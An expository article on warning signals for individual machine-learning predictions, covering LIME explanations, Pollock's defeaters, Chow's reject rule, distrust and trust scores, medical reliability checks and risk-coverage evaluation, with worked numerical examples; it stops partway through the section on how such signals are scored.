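# Warning signals for individual model predictions: reasons to doubt an output, and how they are tested

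## Explaining a prediction and doubting it

A warning signal for an individual prediction is a score, flag or statement that a particular output of a model may be wrong. Engineers add these signals to models that analyze scans, estimate risks or answer questions in plain language, so that the people who receive an output can judge whether to act on it. The signal applies to a single case, whereas an accuracy figure describes a model's record over many cases. It also differs from an explanation, which describes what led the model to the output and tends to support it.

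Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, illustrate the need for warnings with a judge who must grant or refuse bail to a defendant whom a model has rated as high risk. The judge knows that such models have critics and has to decide whether to rely on the rating for this one person. A judge who sets the rating aside may have to justify the ruling, and for that the judge needs reasons to doubt the rating, which an explanation of why the model produced it will not provide.

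The training data in this example are records of past defendants, each with some attributes (age, charge, earlier arrests) and a known outcome. A learning algorithm produces the model by searching for the function that makes the fewest mistakes on these records. A model that outputs a category, such as high or low risk, is a classifier, and one that outputs a number, such as the days until a new arrest, is a regression model. The new defendant is the query point, the single input for which someone requests a prediction. Many classifiers also output a probability for each category, and the highest of these often serves as a confidence score, meaning any number used to rank predictions from most to least likely to be right.

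Good average accuracy does not guarantee accuracy on any single case. Shahbazi and Asudeh explain that learning theory offers a probabilistic guarantee on the expected loss over random cases from the distribution behind the training data. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 defendants resemble the people in the training records, and the model is right for 94% of them but only half of the other 50. It gets 893 and 25 right, so its overall accuracy is 91.8%, although its predictions for the 50 are no better than a coin toss. Shahbazi and Asudeh built a small artificial example of this problem, in which a classifier with test accuracy above 90% mislabeled a point far from most of its training data.

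### What a supporting explanation contains

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely known way to explain single predictions. The paper's first example is a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

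LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed, and runs the model on every copy. Each copy is weighted by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off, so closer copies count more. LIME then fits a linear model g, restricted to a handful of parts, to the real model f by minimising the weighted sum of (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered copies z, and uses the coefficients of g as the explanation.

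In an invented bail case, the model puts the risk at 0.70 for the full record, 0.40 without the earlier arrests, 0.60 without the defendant's youth, and 0.30 without either. A linear model with a baseline of 0.30 and coefficients of 0.30 for the arrests and 0.10 for youth fits all four numbers exactly. From these coefficients, the judge would learn that the arrests raised the rating more than youth did.

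That calculation uses only the model's outputs, not the actual outcome for this defendant or anyone else, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model even when the prediction is wrong. Poor fidelity is also not the main problem with LIME. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on simple classifiers whose important features they knew, it recovered more than 90% of those features. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses a loan example to distinguish why the system denied me credit from why I am not creditworthy.

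In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an image-recognition network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with probability 0.32 against 0.24 for the right answer. LIME traced the label to the fretboard, which both instruments have. The researchers argue that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the answer is wrong, because the network is responding to something sensible. That may be fair for the network in general, but here the added trust would encourage a user to accept a wrong label. Experiments covered later test how often people do so.

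Explanations can also arouse doubt, but only if the reader recognises a bad reason. The same researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its test predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations aroused doubt because everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. An explanation that highlights a fretboard gives readers no such obvious reason for doubt. An implausible explanation does not establish that the output is wrong either, since this classifier would still be right about any wolf standing in snow.

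### Weak grounds and contrary evidence

A model's record can be used to infer that one of its outputs is correct. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls this kind of inference the statistical syllogism: this is an A, an A is very probably a B, so this is a B. Here A is "an output of this model" and B is "correct". The inference is reasonable but defeasible, meaning that new information can force a person to give up the conclusion while keeping every premise. Pollock calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds.

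A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans believes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which rebuts the belief. Then Simon, a reliable friend, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is not evidence about swans, and Herbert may be right by accident, but his word is no longer a reason to give up the belief. In a shorter example from *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994), an object looks red, and then one learns that red lamps are shining on it. The object may still be red, but its look is no longer a reason to think so. Pollock first pointed out this kind of defeater in a 1970 paper, *The structure of epistemic justification*.

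Both kinds of doubt can arise in the bail case. Suppose the defendant is 70 and faces a first charge, and the training data contain almost nobody like that. This raises undercutting doubt, because the high rating has little support, although the defendant may still be dangerous. Suppose instead that the defendant has been on bail four times, came to every hearing and stayed out of trouble. That record is evidence for "low risk", however good the training data were.

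A judge should respond differently to weak grounds for a rating and to contrary evidence. If the grounds are weak, the judge should decide from the rest of the file, as if the model had produced nothing. Switching to "low risk" would be a mistake, because nothing has been offered to support that rating. If there is contrary evidence, the judge has two arguments to weigh, and they may be equally strong. Pollock advises withholding belief in a tie, as one would if two equally trustworthy friends disagreed about whether it was raining. How to act is a separate question, and the answer depends on the harm a wrong choice could do. Picking at random between two picnic sites that seem equally good does no harm, but when the evidence for two diseases is equal, treating the wrong one could do grave harm, and doing nothing may be better.

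Defeat also comes in degrees. McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat* that it can reduce the support for a belief or remove it completely. Warnings about predictions vary in the same way, and a warning's form affects what its reader can do with it.

A bare score, such as 0.62, lets the user rank cases and see how much they differ, but it means little until someone has compared such scores with outcomes. A flag marks every case beyond a threshold the designer has chosen, so a case just over the threshold looks the same as one far over it. In rejection, or abstention, the system withholds the prediction or passes the case to a person because the warning is too strong. A stated reason identifies the defect, for instance that the records include only eleven defendants over 65. The judge can put that reason in a ruling, and either side can check it. Shahbazi and Asudeh designed their distrust measures,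 which they compute from the training data, to supply both a score and a reason of this kind.

### When to reject: Chow's rule

Any system that rejects predictions needs a threshold, and the classic way to set one comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged or worn print as a problem of minimising expected risk. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* credits that paper with introducing rejection into classification. Chow later (1970) gave a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections.

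The rule follows from comparing the expected losses of accepting and rejecting an answer. Suppose a correct prediction has a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. If the model's top answer has probability p of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Rejecting it has a loss of c whether or not it is right. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when 1 − p < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c.

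Suppose a wrong decision does $5,000 of damage and an expert review costs $1,000. Then c is 0.2, and the system should accept only predictions with a probability above 0.8. Accepting a prediction at p = 0.9 costs $500 on average, half the price of a review. At p = 0.7 the average cost is $1,500, so a review is cheaper. With two categories, the preferred answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so if a review costs more than half as much as an error, rejecting a prediction never saves money.

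A batch of 100 invented cases shows the effect on a whole workload. In 60 of them p is 0.95, in 25 it is 0.85 and in 15 it is 0.60. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system accepts the prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions.

| Policy | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 12.75 | 12.8% | 12.75 |
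| Reject below 0.8 (Chow's rule) | 85% | 6.75 | 7.9% | 9.75 |
| Reject below 0.9 | 60% | 3.00 | 5.0% | 11.00 |

The strictest policy has the lowest error rate but a higher loss than Chow's rule, because it sends 25 fairly safe cases to review. A low selective risk alone therefore does not prove that a threshold is good.

Some errors usually do more harm than others. Suppose a wrong "high risk" carries a loss of 1, a wrong "low risk" a loss of 4 and a review by a person a loss of 0.2, and let q be the probability that the defendant reoffends. The expected loss is then 1 − q for "high risk" and 4q for "low risk". "High risk" has a lower expected loss than a review when q is above 0.8, and "low risk" does when q is below 0.05. A person reviews the cases in between. Courts that disagree about the relative harm of the two mistakes will also disagree about the thresholds, and data on defendants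 cannot settle that disagreement.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that p must be the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that this probability is impossible to know exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that with faulty estimates, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that the probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. However, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, some errors in p don't matter, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. At c = 0.2, for example, the decision is the same whether p is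 0.88 or 0.96.

The output probability does sometimes fall on the wrong side of the threshold, though. If a model outputs 0.9 for a group of cases and is right in only 70% of them, the rule accepts every one at an average loss of 0.3, when the loss from review would have been 0.2. Such a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies. A model can be well calibrated across a whole test set and still be poorly calibrated for an unusual subgroup, such as the one that includes the 70-year-old first offender. The classifier may output 0.95 for that defendant even though the training data contains almost no comparable records. A warning that catches such a case has to use something besides the output probability, such as the distance between the query point and the training data.

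### Earlier practice

Chemists have long used a warning of that sort. When they predict a molecule's toxicity or activity from numerical descriptors of its structure, they define an "applicability domain", the range of molecules for which they regard the model as usable. One common check computes a molecule's leverage, a measure of how far its descriptors lie from the centre of the training set, and issues a warning if it exceeds three times the training-set average. This limit equals 3(k + 1)/n, where k is the number of descriptors and n the number of training molecules, so with 5 descriptors and 90 molecules it is 0.2.

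In machine learning, Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, compared nine reliability estimates across 28 data sets and 8 types of regression model. They counted an experiment as a success if the estimate had a statistically significant positive correlation with the size of the error. An estimate can meet this criterion and still miss many bad predictions. The best single estimate succeeded in 54% of experiments. It combined the disagreement among models trained on resampled data with the gap between a prediction and the average outcome of the nearest training examples. An estimate based only on how densely training examples surrounded the query point did not do notably well with any of the models. Choosing an estimate for each data set and model raised the success rate to 73%, though they had time to try this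 on only 15 of the data sets. They also applied the nine estimates to predictions of when cancer would return in 1,035 breast cancer patients, and only the combined estimate tracked the errors.

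## Distrust scores computed from the training data

Shahbazi and Asudeh compute their distrust scores from the training records nearest to the query point, much as Bosnić and Kononenko did for part of their best estimate. They argue that a prediction is unreliable if the data contain too few records like the query point, or if the nearest records have conflicting outcomes. Because both are properties of the data, anyone who holds the records can compute the scores without running the model, and the warnings are the same for every model trained on those records.

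Their artificial example has two classes and four query points. One point lies in a dense area where all the neighbours share a label, so a prediction there should be reliable. Another lies in an equally dense area where the labels are mixed. The remaining two lie far from most of the data, although the few records nearest to each of them share a label. The model got one of these two right and the other wrong, and it was impossible to predict from the training data which would be which.

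### How isolated the query point is

The calculation starts with ρ, the distance from the query point to its k-th nearest training record, where k is a chosen number of neighbours. A small ρ means that similar records are close to the query point. But a distance of 0.3 may be ordinary in one data set and extreme in another, so Shahbazi and Asudeh compare ρ with the same distance for each training record. They define r as the share of training records whose own k-th nearest neighbour is no farther away than ρ. An r of 0.5 means that the query point is about as isolated as a typical record, and an r of 1 means that no training record is more isolated.

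Someone still has to decide how isolated a point must be to count as an outlier. The user supplies an estimate of the share of outliers in the data, say 20%, which puts the boundary at μ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on the scale of r. Since this is only an estimate, Shahbazi and Asudeh treat the boundary as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The outlier probability is the chance that the boundary lies at or below r:

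P_o = Φ((r − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

Shahbazi and Asudeh work this through for ten records with two attributes each, using k = 2.

| Record | Attributes | Distance to second-nearest record |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | (0.61, 0.58) | 0.191 |
| t2 | (0.32, 0.77) | 0.161 |
| t3 | (0.79, 0.41) | 0.247 |
| t4 | (0.13, 0.90) | 0.082 |
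| t5 | (0.74, 0.44) | 0.191 |
| t6 | (0.55, 0.64) | 0.183 |
| t7 | (0.18, 0.85) | 0.147 |
| t8 | (0.93, 0.12) | 0.372 |
| t9 | (0.38, 0.71) | 0.183 |
| t10 | (0.05, 0.92) | 0.147 |

The query point is (0.81, 0.76). Its nearest record is t1, at a distance of 0.269, and the next is t6, at √(0.26² + 0.12²) = 0.286. This makes ρ = 0.286. Only t8 has a larger value in the last column, so r = 0.9. With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, P_o = Φ((0.9 − 0.8)/0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84.

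That figure depends heavily on the settings. Shahbazi and Asudeh's experiments used μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 by default, and with those values the same query point would get Φ(0) = 0.50. Because r cannot exceed 1, these defaults also cap P_o at Φ(1) = 0.84, so a point slightly more isolated than every training record gets the same score as one a hundred times farther out. Shahbazi and Asudeh do offer a procedure for choosing k and the outlier share together, by searching for the values that best separate the most isolated records from the next most isolated ones.

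### How much the neighbours disagree

The uncertainty probability, P_u, depends on the outcomes of the same k neighbours. With two possible labels, let p be the share of neighbours that have one of them. P_u is then the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a group is:

P_u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

P_u is 0 if ten neighbours all have the same label and 1 if they split five to five. It rises quickly in between, to 0.47 for a nine-to-one split and 0.72 for an eight-to-two split. P_u is not the chance of an error, because where nine neighbours in ten have the same label, P_u is 0.47 but a model that always predicted that label would be wrong about one time in ten.

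With more than two labels, the entropy can exceed 1, so Shahbazi and Asudeh rank it as they do the distance. They compute the entropy around every training record, find the share r_u of records whose entropy is no higher than the query point's, and set P_u = Φ((r_u − μ_u)/σ_u). The user again supplies an estimate, this time of the share of the data in uncertain regions. Plots of the sorted entropies usually showed a sharp bend at 10–15% of the records, and Shahbazi and Asudeh suggest that range as a rule of thumb.

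For regression, the sum of squared differences between the neighbours' outcomes and their mean m replaces the entropy:

RSS = Σ (yᵢ − m)²

Suppose three houses near the query point sold for 300, 310 and 320 thousand dollars. Their mean is 310, and the squared deviations from it sum to 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. If they had sold for 200, 310 and 420 thousand, the mean would be the same but the sum would be 24,200. The ranking step then converts the sum into a probability.

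Neither P_o nor P_u depends on the model's answer. If all ten neighbours of a defendant were low risk and the model predicted "high risk", P_u would still be 0, the value for a perfectly certain region.

### The strong and weak measures

Shahbazi and Asudeh combine the two probabilities in two ways. (The 2024 journal version of their paper renames the measures strongRU and weakRU, for representation and uncertainty.)

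- Strong distrust measure: P_o × P_u
- Weak distrust measure: P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

The strong measure is high only if the query point is both isolated and in an uncertain region. The paper describes a high value as a red flag and advises users to ignore the prediction, or at least to treat it with extra caution. The weak measure is high if either condition holds. The paper compares a high value of this measure to a yellow flag, which a user can disregard when little is at stake.

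The ten-point example gives no labels, so we assume here that P_u is 0.30. (With two labels and k = 2, this value would have to come from the ranked version, because the plain entropy could only be 0 or 1.) With P_o = 0.84, the strong measure is 0.84 × 0.30 = 0.252, and the weak measure is 0.84 + 0.30 − 0.252 = 0.888. A user who saw only the strong score would have little cause for concern, although the weak score gives a great deal. The scores differ because the point is isolated but its neighbours mostly agree.

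The components also indicate how the problem could be addressed. If P_o is high, collecting more records like the query point should help. If P_u is high, more records of the same kind will probably show the same mixture of outcomes, and the data lack an attribute that separates those outcomes. Shahbazi and Asudeh drew a mock-up of a loan officer's screen that shows the prediction, the warning, the two components and a one-sentence explanation.

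Multiplying P_o by P_u is correct only if the two events are independent. Shahbazi and Asudeh defend this assumption with an analogy to a bag of paired, biased coins. The biases within a pair may be correlated, but the two coins in any drawn pair land independently. Similarly, for a fixed query point, P_o depends only on the distance and P_u only on the labels. In their experiments, they also found almost no correlation between sparse and uncertain regions.

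This argument makes the formula consistent with its definitions, but it does not settle how to interpret the result. Agreement among neighbours is good evidence about the query point only if the neighbours are close. In the artificial example, the neighbours of the isolated point that the model mislabelled all agreed with the model. The point's P_u was low, so its strong score was low too, and the strong measure would have missed the error. The weak measure would have flagged it, along with the other isolated point, which the model happened to label correctly.

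Neither score is the probability of an error, so Chow's rule cannot be applied directly to either. For example, a weak score of 0.888 does not mean the prediction has an 88.8% chance of being wrong.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

Shahbazi and Asudeh tested whether models make more errors on cases with high distrust scores. They sorted test cases into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and measured the model's error in each bin.

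Points with high distrust are rare by construction, so an ordinary test set contains few of them. To test more of them, the researchers generated 60 synthetic data sets, in which a shape such as the outline of a cat determined the true labels, and tested each model on 6,400 points spread evenly over the whole space. They also used seven real data sets, covering land altitude, house prices, diamond prices, credit-card defaults, incomes, newsgroup articles and handwritten digits. For altitude, a public online service supplied the true value at any coordinate. For most of the others, they moved the outliers from the training data to the test data.

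Error generally rose with distrust. In one synthetic data set, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall; 1 is best) fell almost to zero where the strong measure was between 0.5 and 0.6. For four of the real data sets, Shahbazi and Asudeh report correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 between the distrust bins and either squared error or the false positive rate. The pattern held for several kinds of model, including neural networks that were more than 95% accurate on the articles and digits.

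These correlations compare bin averages and don't measure how well the scores rank individual predictions. Suppose the error rate rose in equal steps from 10% in the lowest of ten equal-sized bins to 19% in the highest. The correlation would be a perfect 1.0, yet a randomly chosen wrong prediction would have a higher distrust score than a randomly chosen correct one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The real increases may be much steeper, but the correlation alone cannot show that.

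Moving outliers from the training data to the test data also favours the measures, because the model then trains on fewer of the cases they are meant to flag. Shahbazi and Asudeh acknowledge this problem, and they got consistent results when they repeated the test on four data sets with the outliers left in the training data. But the test sets still contained many more unusual cases than a bank or court would normally see, and the results do not show what share of the model's errors the warnings would catch.

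The comparison with rival methods uses a single constructed data set with two attributes and three clusters of points. Shahbazi and Asudeh trained a simple classifier on it and chose a query point far from all three clusters. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, gave a single label at every setting they tried, and the classifier itself gave one label a probability close to 1. The weak measure, however, flagged the point. Data coverage, which requires a minimum number of records within a fixed radius, flagged remote areas but not the mixed areas between clusters, and it gave only a yes or no.

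The comparison shows that the methods respond to different things, but not that the weak measure finds more errors, since the researchers did not count errors. The classifier's confident answer at the remote point might have been right. If new points came from the same three clusters, a point far out on one side would most likely belong to the cluster on that side.

### What counts as similar

Every score of this kind depends on a definition of distance, which can have odd consequences. Shahbazi and Asudeh scale each numerical attribute to run from 0 to 1 and turn each category into a column of zeros and ones. In the bail case, two defendants who differ only in the type of charge would be √2, or about 1.41, apart, because they differ by 1 in two columns. The youngest and oldest defendants, if otherwise identical, would be only 1 apart. The encoding would therefore give a different charge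 more weight than an age gap of fifty years, although which should matter more is a question about crime.

Irrelevant attributes also cause trouble, because they add to the distance between cases and can make an ordinary case look isolated. If a relevant attribute is missing, an unusual case can look ordinary. For example, a defendant who has just lost a home may appear to have hundreds of close neighbours if the records do not mention the loss.

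Shahbazi and Asudeh tested some of their choices. Three distance formulas gave broadly consistent scores on a synthetic data set, and two other outlier detectors gave nearly identical results on the income and altitude data. These tests did not vary the attributes. For text and images, computing distances also requires an embedding, a list of numbers that represents each item. The researchers note that their scores can be only as accurate as the embedding.

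They also did not test the scores on people. The judge in the first version of the paper and the loan officer in the second are hypothetical, so it is unknown whether such a user would make better decisions after reading a score of 0.888 and the words "lack of representation".

### The trust score

An older method does take the model's answer into account. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the distance from the query point to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. They first clean the data. Within each class, they find every record's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour (k = 10 in their experiments) and discard a fraction α of the records, those with the largest distances. This stops a stray or mislabelled record from making a class seem closer than it is. The trust score is then

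trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

Suppose that, after this filtering, a defendant's closest low-risk record is 0.10 away and the closest high-risk record is 0.40 away. If the model's answer is "high risk", the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, which is a warning. If the answer is "low risk", the score is 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4, which supports the prediction. The distrust measures would be the same for either answer.

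In Pollock's terms, a low trust score is closer to a rebutting defeater, because it points to a particular other answer, while a high P_o is an undercutting defeater. The trust score can't capture undercutting doubt because it is a ratio of distances, which doesn't reflect how large the distances are. A defendant at distances of 4.0 and 1.0 from the two classes gets the same score as one at 0.40 and 0.10, despite being ten times farther from the nearest record.

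Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough records and under assumptions about the shape of the data, a classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier when the score is high and probably disagrees when the score is low. The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable label given the attributes, but it can still be wrong. If 60% of defendants with a certain record reoffend, the optimal answer for all of them is "high risk", which is wrong for 40%. The researchers therefore say that the score can identify unreasonable decisions, which are not the same as errors.

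In the researchers' experiments on five small benchmark data sets with three kinds of classifier, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On images, the trust score offered little or no improvement, even though the researchers measured distances between the network's internal representations instead of between pixels. They describe the result on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, as essentially negative.

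The theory gives one reason to expect difficulty with high-dimensional data. Part of the error bound for the filtering step shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of records and D the number of dimensions. Halving that part takes 2^(2D) times as much data, which is 16 times as much in two dimensions and about a million times as much in ten. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, as images of real objects may, the surface's number of dimensions replaces D in the bound.

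Later results do not fit a simple division between low and high dimensions. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the trust score with the classifier's confidence and with their own method, NeighborAgg, which learns from a validation set how much weight to give to the query point's neighbours in each class and to the classifier's probabilities. The table gives the failure AUROC, the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one.

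| Data set | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letter recognition | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Letter recognition | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Satellite images of land | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Satellite images of land | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
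| Satellite images of land | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Credit-card default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Credit-card default | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Credit-card default | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The trust score beat plain confidence in only three of these nine comparisons. It did worst on credit-card default, where people with similar records often have different outcomes and a comparison with the optimal classifier is of limited use. On image data, where Jiang and colleagues had found little benefit, it beat plain confidence on two of three data sets and tied on the third. The networks may partly explain the difference, since those Jiang and colleagues used were already right on 93.6% to 99.1% of test images in the three sets where they found little improvement. Xiong and colleagues conclude that neighbours and class probabilities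 contain complementary information, and the results in the last column support this. Unlike the trust score, their method needs extra labelled data to learn the weights.

### Density and local fit in medicine

Medical researchers have developed similar warnings based on two principles, which *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Abu-Hanna and Bellazzi, 2022) defines and applies to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Under the density principle, a prediction is reliable only if the patient resembles the training patients, the same requirement that P_o expresses. Under the local fit principle, the model must also have performed well on the training patients most like this one.

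Local fit and P_u can disagree. Suppose half of a patient's neighbours died and half survived, but the model predicted all of them correctly because a single blood test separates the two groups. P_u is then at its maximum of 1, while local fit is perfect. Local fit is the better guide here, but a flexible model can memorise its training records and then appear accurate around every patient, including those for whom its prediction is no better than a guess.

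Hospitals often cannot share the patient records that these calculations need. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore replace the records with two additional models. For density they use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has practised only on training patients, it reconstructs similar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers a warning. For local fit, they create artificial patients by adding random noise to the real ones. They label each artificial patient "reliable" if the original model was accurate enough on its nearest training patients, and then train a classifier to predict that label for new patients. (Shahbazi and Asudeh offer a similar option, with regression models that estimate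 the neighbour distance and the entropy.)

In a simulation, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 out-of-distribution points (78%). With both principles in use, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 0.86 on the cases judged reliable and 0.68 on the rest. With a rival method based on uncertainty, it was 0.77 and 0.71.

Peracchio and colleagues then tested the density check on a model that predicts whether disability will worsen in patients with multiple sclerosis. They trained the model only on patients diagnosed within 500 days and tested it on 202 others, 165 of whom had waited longer. Neither the model nor the autoencoder was given the length of the delay. The check flagged 140 of the 202 patients, and the model performed considerably better on the remaining 62.

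The check was much less successful at finding the patients with long delays. The median delay was 1,476 days among flagged patients and about 870 among accepted ones, a statistically significant difference. But the lower quartile among accepted patients was 563 days, so roughly three-quarters or more of them had waited longer than anyone in the training data, compared with 82% of the whole test set.

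The check also flagged some groups more often than others. It accepted 50 of 108 patients from towns (46%), but only 9 of 65 from rural areas (14%) and 3 of 29 from cities (10%). It flagged all five patients who were not Caucasian. Peracchio and colleagues suggest using such patterns to detect unfairness. A warning is safer for these patients than a bad prediction, but they still get less help from the model than others do.

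Density alone did poorly in a comparison of five methods. *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability* (Correia, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) tested them on records from a private hospital in Indonesia, using a model that predicts from blood tests, age and sex whether a patient will be treated as an inpatient. The model was right 73% of the time. Two methods based on clusters of records rated almost every prediction either wholly reliable or, more often, wholly unreliable. A third counted nearby records in the predicted class. Among actual outpatients, the model's error rate was about the same in this method's highest reliability band as in its lowest.

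The method that combined density with local fit did best. It multiplies three numbers: the count of training records within a set distance of the patient, as a share of a required nine; the share of those records whose true label matches the prediction; and the share for which the model gives the same answer as for the patient. If a patient has six such neighbours, five of them have the predicted label and the model gives all six the same answer as the patient, the score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.56. Errors generally became rarer as the score rose and almost disappeared above 0.8. This is a loose version of local fit, because the third number measures the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Correia and colleagues obtained similar results on ten random splits of the data, but they used one simple model and data from one hospital, with only 442 test patients in each split.

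### Familiar genes in unfamiliar pairs

A case can also be new in a way that its distance from the training data does not capture. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) studied models that predict how a cell will respond when a biologist alters the activity of two genes at once. Laboratories cannot test every pair, so they use such models to choose which experiments to run. In the main tests, the training data included cells with each gene altered on its own, but none with the pair altered together. Both genes therefore look familiar, but the model still has to predict how they interact.

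Gao compared several warning scores on 75 test predictions from GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. For each score, Gao removed the predictions with the strongest warnings and recalculated the average error of the rest. If the score works, this error should fall.

| Score used to reject predictions | Change in error after rejecting 20% | Change after rejecting 50% |
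|---|---|---|
| Additive disagreement | −19% | −38% |
| Distance to the five nearest training cases | −6% | −16% |
| Variation among three trained copies of the model | −4% | −17% |
| Random numbers | −1% | −6% |
| Mahalanobis distance from the training data | +2% | +7% |
| Dissimilarity to the single nearest training case | +12% | +29% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, adjusted for how the features vary together. Rejecting predictions by this score made the results slightly worse, though with so few predictions the small change may be due to chance. In the last row, the pairs most similar to a training case tended to have the largest errors, so a laboratory that kept only the most similar half of the predictions would have had an average error 29% higher than if it had kept them all. This score's definition differs from that of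 the distance in the second row mainly in using one neighbour instead of five, yet the two scores had opposite effects.

The five-neighbour distance was also unreliable with other models. Gao tested it in 19 combinations of model and data set. In eight of these combinations, rejecting the most distant 20% of cases increased the error.

Additive disagreement, the score that did best, is the average absolute difference between the model's prediction for a pair of genes and the sum of the two genes' measured individual effects. It does not use distance. A large value means the model has predicted a strong interaction for a pair that was not in its training data. The prediction may still be right, because some genes do interact strongly.

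The score worked well with GEARS partly because the plain sum was more accurate than GEARS on all 75 predictions, so departures from the sum were usually mistakes. A laboratory would have done better to use the sum every time. The score's failure AUROC also fell from 0.99 to 0.62 when Gao measured error over only the 20 genes that responded most to each pair.

Additive disagreement cannot be computed if one of the genes is new, because its single effect is unknown. In Gao's third data set, which consisted of such cases, the five-neighbour distance was sometimes useful. Rejecting the most distant 20% of predictions reduced the error by about 12% for two of the five models and by 6% for a third, but slightly increased it for the other two.

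## How warning signals are scored and compared

Researchers tested the distance scores described so far in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. A score can do well on one test and badly on another.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) described the same problem in image classification, where four research fields had developed confidence scores, each with its own tests. They ran methods from all four fields on one benchmark. The simplest method, which uses the probability the classifier gives to its answer, performed best overall. That result depends partly on how the benchmark turns a ranking of predictions into a number.

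### Ten predictions, ranked two ways

Suppose a model makes ten predictions and three are wrong. Two warning systems, A and B, each rank these predictions from most to least confident. Each row of the table shows a looser threshold, which accepts one more prediction from each ranking. Selective risk is the error rate among the predictions accepted so far.

| Coverage | A: newly accepted prediction | A: selective risk | B: newly accepted prediction | B: selective risk |
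|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | wrong | 1.00 |
| 20% | right | 0 | right | 0.50 |
| 30% | right | 0 | right | 0.33 |
| 40% | right | 0 | right | 0.25 |
| 50% | wrong | 0.20 | right | 0.20 |
| 60% | right | 0.17 | right | 0.17 |
| 70% | wrong | 0.29 | right | 0.14 |
| 80% | wrong | 0.38 | right | 0.13 |
| 90% | right | 0.33 | wrong | 0.22 |
| 100% | right | 0.30 | wrong | 0.30 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A user who wants to accept 40% of the predictions should choose A, because none of the accepted predictions are wrong at that coverage, while a user who wants to accept 80% should choose B. At full coverage the ranking makes no difference, because every prediction is accepted.

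The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. With ten predictions, the AURC is the average of the ten selective risks. It is 0.166 for A and 0.324 for B.

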